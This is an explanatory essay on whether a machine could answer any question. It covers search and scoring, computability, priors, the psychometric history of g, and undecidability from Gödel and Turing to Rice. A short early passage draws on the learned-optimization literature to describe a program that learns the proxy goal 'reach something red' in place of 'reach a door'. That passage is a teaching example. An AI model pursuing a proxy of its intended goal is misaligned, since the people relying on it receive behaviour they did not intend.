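# Whether a general intelligence that can answer any question could be built

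## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. People have it to some degree, and computer scientists have tried to build machines that have it since the 1950s. On some accounts, a machine with enough of it could answer any question, such as how to cure a disease, whether a theorem is true, or what a market will do next year. Other researchers hold that no such machine is possible, or that the phrase "general intelligence" refers to nothing real. The dispute involves psychologists, logicians, computer scientists and physicists, who often use the same words in different senses.

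The idea of a machine that can answer anything combines two claims. The unity claim is that a single capacity underlies success at every kind of question, so that whatever makes a mind good at geometry would, in larger amounts, also make it good at medicine. The machine claim is that people could build a machine with this capacity. The unity claim could be true even if no machine could ever have the capacity. A machine might also answer a great many questions without the capacity, if it held a million narrow programs and passed each question to the right one. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), a critique of inferring intelligence from test scores, raises the possibility that intelligence is "a family of loosely related, context-sensitive abilities". In that case the unity claim is false, but a machine made of narrow programs remains an option.

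### How a search can answer a question

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of candidates for one that scores high on a given measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contrasts an optimiser with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for anything. The optimiser is the person who looked through possible tools until one held water. An optimiser answers questions when the candidates are possible answers and the score measures how good each answer is.

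Suppose we want to find a whole number, other than 1 and 8,633, that divides 8,633 exactly. If two numbers multiply to 8,633, one of them is at most 92, because 93 × 93 is already 8,649. So the candidates are the numbers from 2 to 92, and each scores 1 if it leaves no remainder and 0 otherwise. A search that tries them in order needs no insight into numbers. It fails from 2 to 88 and succeeds at 89 (89 × 97 = 8,633).

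The search does have to be of manageable size. For a number of 100 digits, the same method may have to try 10⁵⁰ candidates, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe. Better methods can handle 100 digits, but they also take too long at some larger size.

The search also needs a score that accurately reflects whether an answer is correct. Suppose a programmer looking for a divisor of 8,633 saves effort by checking only the last digit of each candidate, since any divisor of a number ending in 3 must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Every true divisor passes this test, but so does 3, which does not divide 8,633. The search would stop at 3, and a faster computer would produce the same wrong answer sooner.

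A faulty score can go unnoticed for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two goals would lead the program to different places.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a score useful for training an AI system. People agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with the quality of the answer, and the score ranks answers by how good they are. The remainder test for 8,633 has all of these except the last. It scores 88 no higher than 5, although 88 is only one away from the factor 89, so a near miss doesn't help the search decide where to look next.

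### Programs, Turing machines and exponential growth

Saying what no machine could ever do requires a definition of "machine" that does not depend on current hardware. The mathematician Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A program is a finite list of instructions that leaves nothing to judgement, such as "go through the list and keep the largest number so far". A Turing machine is about the simplest device that can follow a program. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step it reads one square, and a fixed rule for its current state and that symbol determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and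 goes back to state 1. On a blank tape it writes 010101 and so on forever.

Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other Turing machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step. This is why one laptop can run both a chess program and a payroll program. A universal machine is general in an exact sense, but this sense leaves open where the programs come from.

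A result is computable if some program can work it out in a finite number of steps. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, which holds that any possible computation can be carried out by some Turing machine. The definition deliberately allows unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. If a proof shows that a Turing machine cannot do something even with unlimited resources, then no computer that anyone could build will do it.

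A computable problem can be impractical to solve if the number of steps grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by a fixed factor each time the problem gets one unit larger. The settings on a combination lock grow this way. A lock with three wheels has 1,000 settings, one with four has 10,000, and one with twenty has 10²⁰. Polynomial growth is much slower. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

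Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Aaronson concedes that this rule can mislead. For example, a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far quicker in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He defends the rule because polynomial methods have so often turned out to be the practical ones.

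### Kinds of question

An optimiser needs a score, and questions differ in where a score could come from.

A question is checkable if someone can verify a proposed answer quickly, even if finding the answer is slow. Examples include finding a divisor of 8,633 and solving a Sudoku puzzle. Checking is not always easier than solving. In Wei's example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, though both are quick. Preparation can also make a slow check fast, as an answer key does for a competition problem and a good set of test cases does for software.

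Nobody can score a forecast until its date arrives. A forecast of rain in Lisbon on the first of March is easy to check on the second. Before then, a forecaster can only score the method on past cases and rely on the future to resemble them. Some forecasts also affect the outcome they predict. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual domains), observes that a market forecast can move the market, while a weather forecast does not affect the weather.

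Other questions need new observations. Wei gives the example of proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment, while learning whether the diet is good for them takes years. The answer isn't in any library, so someone has to run a trial. For some questions, the necessary observations are no longer possible. Someone could once have easily observed what a particular Roman shopkeeper ate on a particular morning, but if every trace has gone, the evidence that remains is consistent with many different answers.

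A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. Turing proved, for example, that no program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever print a 0. A single question in an undecidable class may still be easy to answer. The two-state machine described above prints a 0 at its first step.

Finally, some questions have no agreed standard for a right answer. People can know all the facts and still disagree about which of two novels is better, or whether a city should spend its surplus on schools or hospitals. According to *The Structure of Opacity*, a superintelligence could lay out the trade-offs in such a choice, but it could not derive an answer from conflicting values unless people first supplied a procedure for resolving the conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers. Either way, an optimiser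 must work with a score that somebody chose.

Many real questions mix these kinds. Answering "How can doctors cure this disease?" involves searching through molecules, running a trial on patients, predicting how the next patient will respond, and judging which side effects are worth bearing.

### Priors and inductive bias

To make a forecast, a learner has to generalise from cases it has seen to cases it has not, and logic alone does not justify that step. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use the old example of the sunrise. The Sun has risen every day so far, but it does not follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. A learner that expects the sunrise has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. A prior is one way to write down such a bias. It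 is the set of probabilities a learner gives to the possibilities before it sees any data. For example, a gambler might start out 99% sure that a new coin is fair.

Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example small enough that one can count every possibility. A hidden rule assigns to each number from 0 to 18 another number from 0 to 18. A learner sees that the rule takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that the rule leaves every number unchanged, and so takes 0 to 0. The formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three observations equally well, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. At 0 it gives −352, which becomes 9 in an arithmetic that wraps round after 18, as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12.

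About 288 quintillion rules (19¹⁶) fit the data, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them produce each of the nineteen possible values at 0. A learner whose prior gave every rule the same probability would therefore still give each value a 1 in 19 chance, as it did before seeing any data. A learner with the same data but a prior that favoured short formulas would bet on 0.

### The ladder of possibility

To call a question-answering machine "possible" may mean any of several things, some much stronger than others. They form a rough ladder.

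The lowest standard is that an idea be coherent, meaning that people could recognise the thing it describes if they met it. Aaronson uses the word this way in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, whereas Pinker, a psychologist, had used it to mean "physically realizable". In Aaronson's usage, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but a square circle is not.

A formal definition goes further and states in exact mathematical terms what would count. Solomonoff induction meets this standard. It is a rule for prediction that covers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as an ideal for inference with unlimited computing power, but it is not computable, so no program can carry it out exactly. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter based on it, is not computable either.

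A computable procedure can still take too long to be useful. A program that looks for a proof of a theorem by trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand binary symbols is computable, and it is certain to find a proof of that length if there is one. But as Aaronson remarks, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the program finishes. The procedure must therefore also run in feasible time, which theorists usually take to mean polynomial time.

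The most demanding standard is a physically realisable machine, one that could exist and work under the laws of nature with finite matter, energy and time. Running in polynomial time does not guarantee that a machine can be built. For example, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient by the textbook rule, but it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps for an input of only two symbols.

A failure on one rung applies only to the exact thing under discussion. An uncomputable ideal may have computable approximations, and a problem that is infeasible in its worst cases may be easy in the cases people care about. A builder also does not have to climb the rungs in order. Human brains exist, so they are physically realisable, although nobody has formally defined everything they do.

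### Three senses of "general"

The word "general" has at least three senses in this debate, and evidence for generality in one sense may be irrelevant to the others.

The oldest comes from the study of human differences. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, the general factor or g, explains this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one statistical component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores on a set of tests. This figure describes how people's scores vary together and does not measure how many tasks any of them can perform.

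"General" can also mean broadly competent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so both breadth and depth count. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, whose work Johnson summarised for the University of California, grade the evidence for general intelligence in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They do not require a general intelligence to surpass humans.

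In a third usage, a general system is one that can learn anything learnable, whatever it can do now. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an argument with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that the architecture of a general system is "capable of learning anything computable" given enough time, memory and data (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) similarly defines general intelligence as a capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. A newborn child has much of this ability despite having almost no broad competence, whereas a program with a vast store of fixed skills but no way to add to them lacks it.

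*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents his side of the argument. Its classification of definitions of general intelligence is useful even to readers who reject its conclusions. It classifies them by whether the system must do tasks out of the box or only be able to learn them, and by how far the tasks extend: to anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do. It reserves the term "universal intelligence" for the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, which is what the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to include in 2007. The difference between doing and learning matters for a machine that answers questions, because one that could master any subject, given enough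 time and data, would be general in Hassabis's sense but might still be unable to answer a question when it was asked.

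## From 1904: the common factor in human test scores

The oldest evidence for the unity claim comes from two English schools. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) asked whether people who do well at one mental task also do well at unrelated ones. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested how finely the 24 oldest children could tell apart musical notes, shades and weights. He compared the results with rankings of their cleverness in school and their common sense outside it. At a preparatory school for boys bound for Harrow, he compared the boys' pitch discrimination with their age-adjusted class ranks in four subjects and a ranking of their musical talent.

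A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where the best at one task are the worst at the other, through 0, where the scores have no linear relation, to 1, where they match perfectly. Spearman's best-known table covers the 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
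| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive. Musical talent even went together more closely with classics than with the ability to tell notes apart.

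Spearman also noticed that the numbers fall fairly steadily from the top left to the bottom right. A single common ability would produce this pattern. Each measure would reflect the ability to some degree, and the correlation between any two measures would be the product of their degrees. The classics column should then be a fixed multiple of the maths column. It is 1.24 times as large in the row for French, 1.22 in English and 1.24 in music, but 1.47 in pitch. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else each activity requires is specific to it. The words in brackets allowed that the common element might be several things, and he declined to say what it was in psychological terms.

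The samples were very small. With 22 boys, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. When Spearman corrected the village results for errors of measurement, he got a correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination. No true correlation can exceed 1, but he took the result as a sign that the two coincided completely.

Larger studies had found much weaker links. Spearman recalculated the results of an American study of about 1,100 schoolchildren and found a correlation of only 0.19 between reaction time and teachers' ratings of ability. At Columbia University, laboratory tests had an average correlation of 0.06 with students' marks. Spearman objected that the Columbia testers had rushed through 22 tests in 45 minutes, and that university students differ less in ability than schoolchildren do, which lowers correlations.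 Both objections are reasonable, but he raised them only after the results were known.

### How factor analysis works

Spearman's paper began what psychologists now call factor analysis, a family of methods for summarising many correlated scores with a few variables. A closely related method, principal component analysis, is easier to work through by hand. It first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores spread around their average). It then finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance is called its eigenvalue.

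Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Since no test stands out, each gets the same weight, which must be ½. The sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from the tests themselves and 6 from the six pairs, each counted twice at 0.5. Halving the scores divides the variance by four, so the eigenvalue is 2.5. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 62.5% of it. The other three components account for 12.5% each.

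For n tests that all correlate at r, the first component's eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, Kyllonen reports correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 among the maths, verbal, science and problem-solving scores in PISA, the international survey of school pupils. The first component of four such scores would account for between 85% and 92.5% of the variance, compared with about 68% for the six measures in Spearman's table.

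A factor differs slightly from a component because it only has to account for what the tests share. In the example, a common factor that correlates at about 0.71 with every test reproduces all the correlations between tests, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A test's correlation with the factor is called its loading, and the square of the loading is the factor's share of the variance in that test, which here is 50%. The component reaches 62.5% because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Two researchers can therefore report different percentages for the same data because one used a factor and the other a component.

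### Is the first component a finding?

Critics of g sometimes point out that any table of test scores has a first component. Even four uncorrelated tests have one, which accounts for 25% of the variance.

A large share for the first component isn't enough to support g either. Suppose that tests A and B correlate at 0.5, and so do C and D, but A and B each correlate at −0.5 with both C and D. The first component again takes 62.5% of the variance, but now A and B have positive weights while C and D have negative ones. It describes a trade-off: people who are good at A and B tend to be bad at C and D. Human abilities could have worked like this, for example if every hour spent on words meant an hour less on numbers. That the correlations are all positive is an empirical finding, not something arithmetic guarantees. Given that finding, it follows mathematically that every test has a positive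 loading on the first component.

Researchers have since found this common factor far beyond Spearman's schools. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets published between 1925 and 1987. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists 19 countries of origin for the data. Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones such as visual perception and memory above them, and a general factor at the top. According to Kyllonen, models in this tradition attribute 30–70% of the differences between people on any one test to the general factor. Most of the countries in Carroll's data were Western, but Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, found the same factor elsewhere.

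The evidence counts against the possibility that psychologists produced the pattern by choosing similar tests. Spearman had already included pitch discrimination, and during the Second World War a US Army unit tried to write a test for every mental function it could think of, including foresight, mechanics and spatial orientation. Kyllonen still describes positive correlations between cognitive tests as universal. However, most of these tests fit into a single sitting, and the scores may be a poor guide to how well someone would run a laboratory for ten years.

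### Thomson's dice

A single cause behind all four tests in the example, such as the speed at which nerves carry signals, could produce correlations of 0.5. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised that many separate causes could produce the same correlations, even if none of them affected every test.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) argued his case by representing a boy's score on a test as the total of several dice. Any dice that two tests shared counted towards both totals, which made the totals correlate. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

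Thomson designed ten such tests using 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each and 36 belonged to several, but none belonged to more than five. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce the scores of 36 imaginary boys. The resulting table passed the check Spearman then used to detect a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand real subjects to distinguish his arrangement from one with a true general factor. He concluded only that Spearman's mathematics could not settle whether general ability existed.

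Spearman protested that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed, and replied that nobody could rule out a similar arrangement in the mind. Later versions of his theory needed no special arrangement, because each test drew at random on a large pool of small, independent abilities, which he called bonds.

This version reproduces the worked example. If the pool contains 1,000 equally important bonds and each test draws on 500 of them at random, any two tests will share about 250 bonds, so their correlation will be about 250/500, or 0.5. Most of the correlations will fall within 0.03 of that value. The first component of four such tests accounts for about 62.5% of the variance, just as it does when there is one common cause. With twenty tests, it would still account for more than half. Yet the chance that a given bond belongs to all twenty tests is about one in a million, so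 almost certainly no bond in the pool is common to all of them.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. If any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability. When two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, their expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂, which has the same form as a product of two loadings on g. Tredoux also objects that hard problems require many steps in the right order, which bonds working independently cannot organise.

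The objection about order is strong if the bonds are meant as a theory of how people think. The charge of circularity is weaker, because in the example with twenty tests no single bond is general in Spearman's sense of being involved in everything. Because the formulas match, a table of correlations cannot be used to decide between Spearman and Thomson.

### Thurstone's separate abilities

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone also challenged Spearman, giving a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students. In 1938 he argued for seven separate abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

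Even Spearman's data showed signs of such groupings. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, he found that what the Latin pair shared overlapped by only 74% with what the French pair shared. Later research supports the idea that tests form groups. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* reports that tests correlate more strongly when they use the same kind of material, such as words or shapes, or call for the same mental operation on different material.

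Whether such clusters refute g depends on how the abilities relate to one another. Three verbal tests might correlate with each other at 0.6, as might three spatial tests, while each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. A single factor cannot reproduce these correlations, but a verbal factor and a spatial factor can if they correlate with each other at 0.5. A general factor also fits exactly if it contributes 0.3 to every correlation and separate verbal and spatial factors each add another 0.3 within their own group. Thurstone at first treated his abilities as independent but later allowed them to correlate, which meant that a higher-level general factor could account for those correlations.

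Carroll's three layers combine Spearman's and Thurstone's views. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of his data with newer methods and found that in most cases he had probably extracted too many broad abilities. Nearly all of the broad abilities added little to what the general factor captured. This favours Spearman over the early Thurstone as a description of test scores, but it doesn't rule out Thomson's theory, in which bonds would also produce a dominant general factor.

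### Abilities that help or limit one another

Spearman and Thomson both explained the correlations between test scores by something the tests have in common. In 2006, *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, showed that these correlations can arise even if the tests have nothing in common at the start. In their model, called mutualism, abilities help one another grow as a child develops. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading teaches new words.

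In a simplified version with four abilities, each ability has its own natural level, which varies from child to child independently of the other three. Each also gains 0.16 of a point for every point the child has in each of the others. Once growth levels off, the abilities correlate at about 0.5. These are the same correlations as in the worked example's table, but here the abilities have no common cause and no shared parts.

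van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, draw a strong conclusion. If mutualism is right, g is an index with no causal role, and looking for it in the brain or the genes is useless. A cost-of-living index works the same way. It rises when many prices rise, but it does not make bread more expensive.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They suggest that most tests draw on a limited set of control processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, along with processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. This resembles Thomson's sampling, except that the control processes act as bottlenecks. Someone who loses track of the third step of a puzzle will fail it, however good their spatial skills are. In Thomson's model, bonds add up, so strength in one can make up for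 weakness in another.

Kyllonen reports a strong overlap among working memory, control of attention and fluid ability, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He also describes fluid ability as identical or nearly identical to the general factor. This evidence fits process overlap theory well, but it fits equally well with the view that the general factor is a single capacity, working memory.

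Experiments could distinguish between these explanations better than more correlational data could. If mutualism is right, teaching a child one skill should eventually improve others that depend on it, and correlations should strengthen as children develop. If one fixed property of the brain causes all the correlations, teaching one skill should not improve the others.

### Differences between people and mechanisms in the mind

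McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes psychometric g, the factor that statisticians extract from scores, from theoretical g, the still unidentified brain mechanism that produces it. Psychologists often merge Carroll's model with John Horn's model of broad abilities. Horn accepted that the factor could be extracted but denied that it was an ability. Carroll thought g might reflect something biological, but he wrote that nobody had adequately shown it to be a "true ability" independent of more specific ones.

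The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but the evidence for any particular mechanism behind it is much weaker, because at least three mechanisms can produce the same table of test correlations.

Factor analysis also cannot detect anything that everyone has to the same degree, because it works only on differences between people. Almost everyone can learn a language, and this ability is essential to most mental tests, but if all the test-takers had it equally, it would contribute nothing to g. *Binet's Error* makes the related argument that the mechanisms that make children more capable with age differ from those that make one child more capable than another of the same age.

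A large g cannot establish the unity claim, because that claim is about what a mind contains. Thomson's pool of bonds produces a large g without any single general capacity. Conversely, a thousand identical copies of a perfectly general machine would have no g, because their scores would differ only by luck.

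## 1928 to 1953: questions that no machine can settle

In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether one mechanical method could settle every problem in logic. Test scores cannot show whether one capacity lies behind all thinking, but this question about generality turned out to have a provable answer. They called it the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". They wanted a procedure that takes any formula of first-order logic and decides, in a finite number of steps, whether it is universally valid. First-order logic is the language of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", with symbols for properties and relations. A formula is universally valid if it is true whatever its symbols stand for. "Everything is either F or not F" is valid, but "something is F" is not, because F could stand for being a unicorn, and there are no unicorns.

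The requested procedure would have applied well beyond logic. If a theory has a finite list of axioms A, a statement T follows from them exactly when "if A, then T" is valid, so a single procedure for testing validity would settle what follows from the axioms of any such theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Moses Schönfinkel, who worked in Hilbert's group, called finding such a procedure "the problem of 'solving all problems'". He included problems outside mathematics because he believed that the world is written in mathematical characters.

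Logicians had reasons for optimism, because they could already handle large parts of the problem. If a formula only combined whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", they could test every combination of true and false, which takes eight checks for three statements. Leopold Löwenheim had a method for formulas that mention properties but not relations, and Frank Ramsey and others had methods for formulas with restricted patterns of "every" and "some". In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that every valid formula has a proof, so a machine that lists all possible proofs will eventually confirm any valid formula. If the formula is not valid, though, the machine will keep listing proofs forever, and its operator can never tell whether a proof of the formula is still to come.

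Some mathematicians hoped that no procedure existed. G. H. Hardy told a Cambridge audience in 1928 that if there were one, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". John von Neumann also doubted that there was one, but admitted he had no idea how to prove it. Someone could prove that a procedure existed by producing it, but proving that none existed required a definition of what counts as a procedure, which nobody had yet given.

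### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves at least one of the two for every statement in its language. Hilbert assumed in 1928 that the standard axioms of arithmetic were complete. If they had been, a machine could have settled any arithmetical statement by listing proofs until it found one of the statement or of its negation.

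In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is a calculation, like checking whether 89 divides 8,633. For any such system F, he could then write an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.

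Suppose that F contained a proof of G. The proof would have a code number, and a calculation within F could confirm that this number codes a proof of G. That calculation would amount to a proof in F that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true. To show that F contains no proof of G's negation either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a way to do without the stronger assumption.

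No consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem, and it follows from the first. The argument that G is true if F is consistent is simple enough to carry out within F. If F also contained a proof of its own consistency, the two together would give a proof of G, which a consistent F cannot contain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem concerns proof within one particular system and is often misunderstood to mean that some truths are beyond all proof. Anyone can add G to F as a new axiom, although the enlarged system will have its own Gödel sentence.

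Goodstein's theorem is a more natural example. To build the sequence that starts at 4, we write 4 as 2², replace each 2 with a 3 to get 3³, or 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. We then write 26 using powers of 3, replace each 3 with a 4 and subtract 1 again, which gives 41. Raising the base by 1 each time gives 60, 83, 109 and so on. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of this kind eventually falls to 0, though the one that starts at 4 takes more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to get there. His proof used methods stronger than Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the theorem cannot be proved within that system.

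Some important theories are complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed this in 1929 for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later showed it for first-order Euclidean geometry. A machine can settle every statement in either theory.

### The halting problem

Incompleteness left Hilbert and Ackermann's problem open. Even if a system could neither prove nor disprove some statements, a machine might still be able to tell, for every statement, whether the system contained a proof of it. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) ruled this out. His definition of a machine supplied the precise definition of a procedure that the problem had lacked. He showed how to write, for each Turing machine, a logical formula that has a proof exactly when that machine prints a 0. A decision procedure for logic would therefore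 determine which machines ever print a 0, and he had already proved that no machine can do this. Church reached the same conclusion independently that year.

Textbooks usually present the result through the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, traced the familiar proof to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, because the halting problem is almost the same as his problem about printing. If a program is changed to print a special symbol just before it stops, then asking whether it stops is the same as asking whether it ever prints that symbol.

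Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it never will. If it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day or never. A general test for whether a program stops would be very useful. For example, it would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception. The conjecture is true if and only if this program never stops.

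To prove that no such test exists, suppose that someone has written one and called it `halts(p, x)`. It always finishes, and it returns "true" if program p stops on input x and "false" if p runs forever. Programs are text, so a program can take any program as its input, even itself. With the test in hand, one could write another program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
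        stop
```

Given any program p, `contrary` uses the test to check whether p would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If `contrary` stops when run on its own text, the test must have returned "false", which means that `contrary` runs forever. If it runs forever, the test must have returned "true", which means that it stops. Both cases are contradictory, and every part of `contrary` other than the test is easy to write, so the test cannot exist.

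Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In the table below, each row is a program, and each column is the text of a program given as input to the row's program. The entries are invented.

| | Text of 1 | Text of 2 | Text of 3 | Text of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **stops** | runs | stops | stops |
| Program 2 | runs | **runs** | stops | runs |
| Program 3 | stops | stops | **stops** | runs |
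| Program 4 | runs | stops | runs | **runs** |
| `contrary` | runs | stops | runs | stops |

The last row differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second, and so on down the diagonal. If the table listed every possible program, `contrary` would differ from all of them, so it could not be a program. Hilary Putnam later used a diagonal argument against computable methods of prediction, and David Wolpert used one against devices that infer facts about the universe containing them.

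The proof applies to programs of any speed or memory, however they were written, so it also covers programs that learn. As *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) observes, a language model may give a confident answer about whether a piece of code will terminate, but it cannot be right about all code. The theorem gives no error rate, so how often the model is wrong has to be measured by experiment.

The undecidability of the halting problem also implies incompleteness. Suppose a formal system proved no false statements and could prove or disprove every statement of the form "program p stops on input x". A machine could then answer every halting question by listing the system's proofs until it found one for the statement or its negation. Since no machine can answer every halting question, any formal system that proves no false statements must leave some of them unsettled.

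### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from whether a program stops to what it outputs. If the set of numbers a program can output has a certain property for some programs but not for others, no general method can tell from a program whether its set has that property. The same is true of properties of the relation between a program's inputs and its outputs. The theorem does not cover the text of a program, such as whether it contains the word "delete", or what happens in its first thousand steps, both of which are easy to check.

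The theorem covers practical questions, such as whether a sorting program puts every possible list in the right order or whether a payment program will ever output a particular customer's card number.

Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College set out the usual proof, which turns any such test into a halting test. Suppose a programmer has a test for whether a program sorts correctly, and wants to know whether program T stops on input x. She writes a new program that takes a list, runs T on x, ignores the result and then sorts the list by a reliable method. If T stops on x, the new program sorts every list correctly. If T runs forever, the new program never sorts anything. Her test would therefore tell her whether T stops on x, and no test can do that in every case.

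### What the theorems leave open

No machine can correctly answer every halting question, every question about validity in first-order logic, or every question about a property that Rice's theorem covers. If "any question" includes every member of even one of these classes, a machine that can answer any question is impossible.

The theorems do not show, however, that finding the answer to any particular question is impossible. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer, either a program that only prints "yes" or one that only prints "no" gives it. For a million such questions, a program could look up the answers in a table. The difficulty is finding out which program or table is right. Turing made a similar point about an uncomputable sequence of digits. As far as he knew, it might be possible to calculate any given number of them, "but not by a uniform process". Mathematicians would sometimes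 have to invent a new method to calculate more digits, and his proof does not rule out that people, or the AI systems that have recently proved famous conjectures, could do so.

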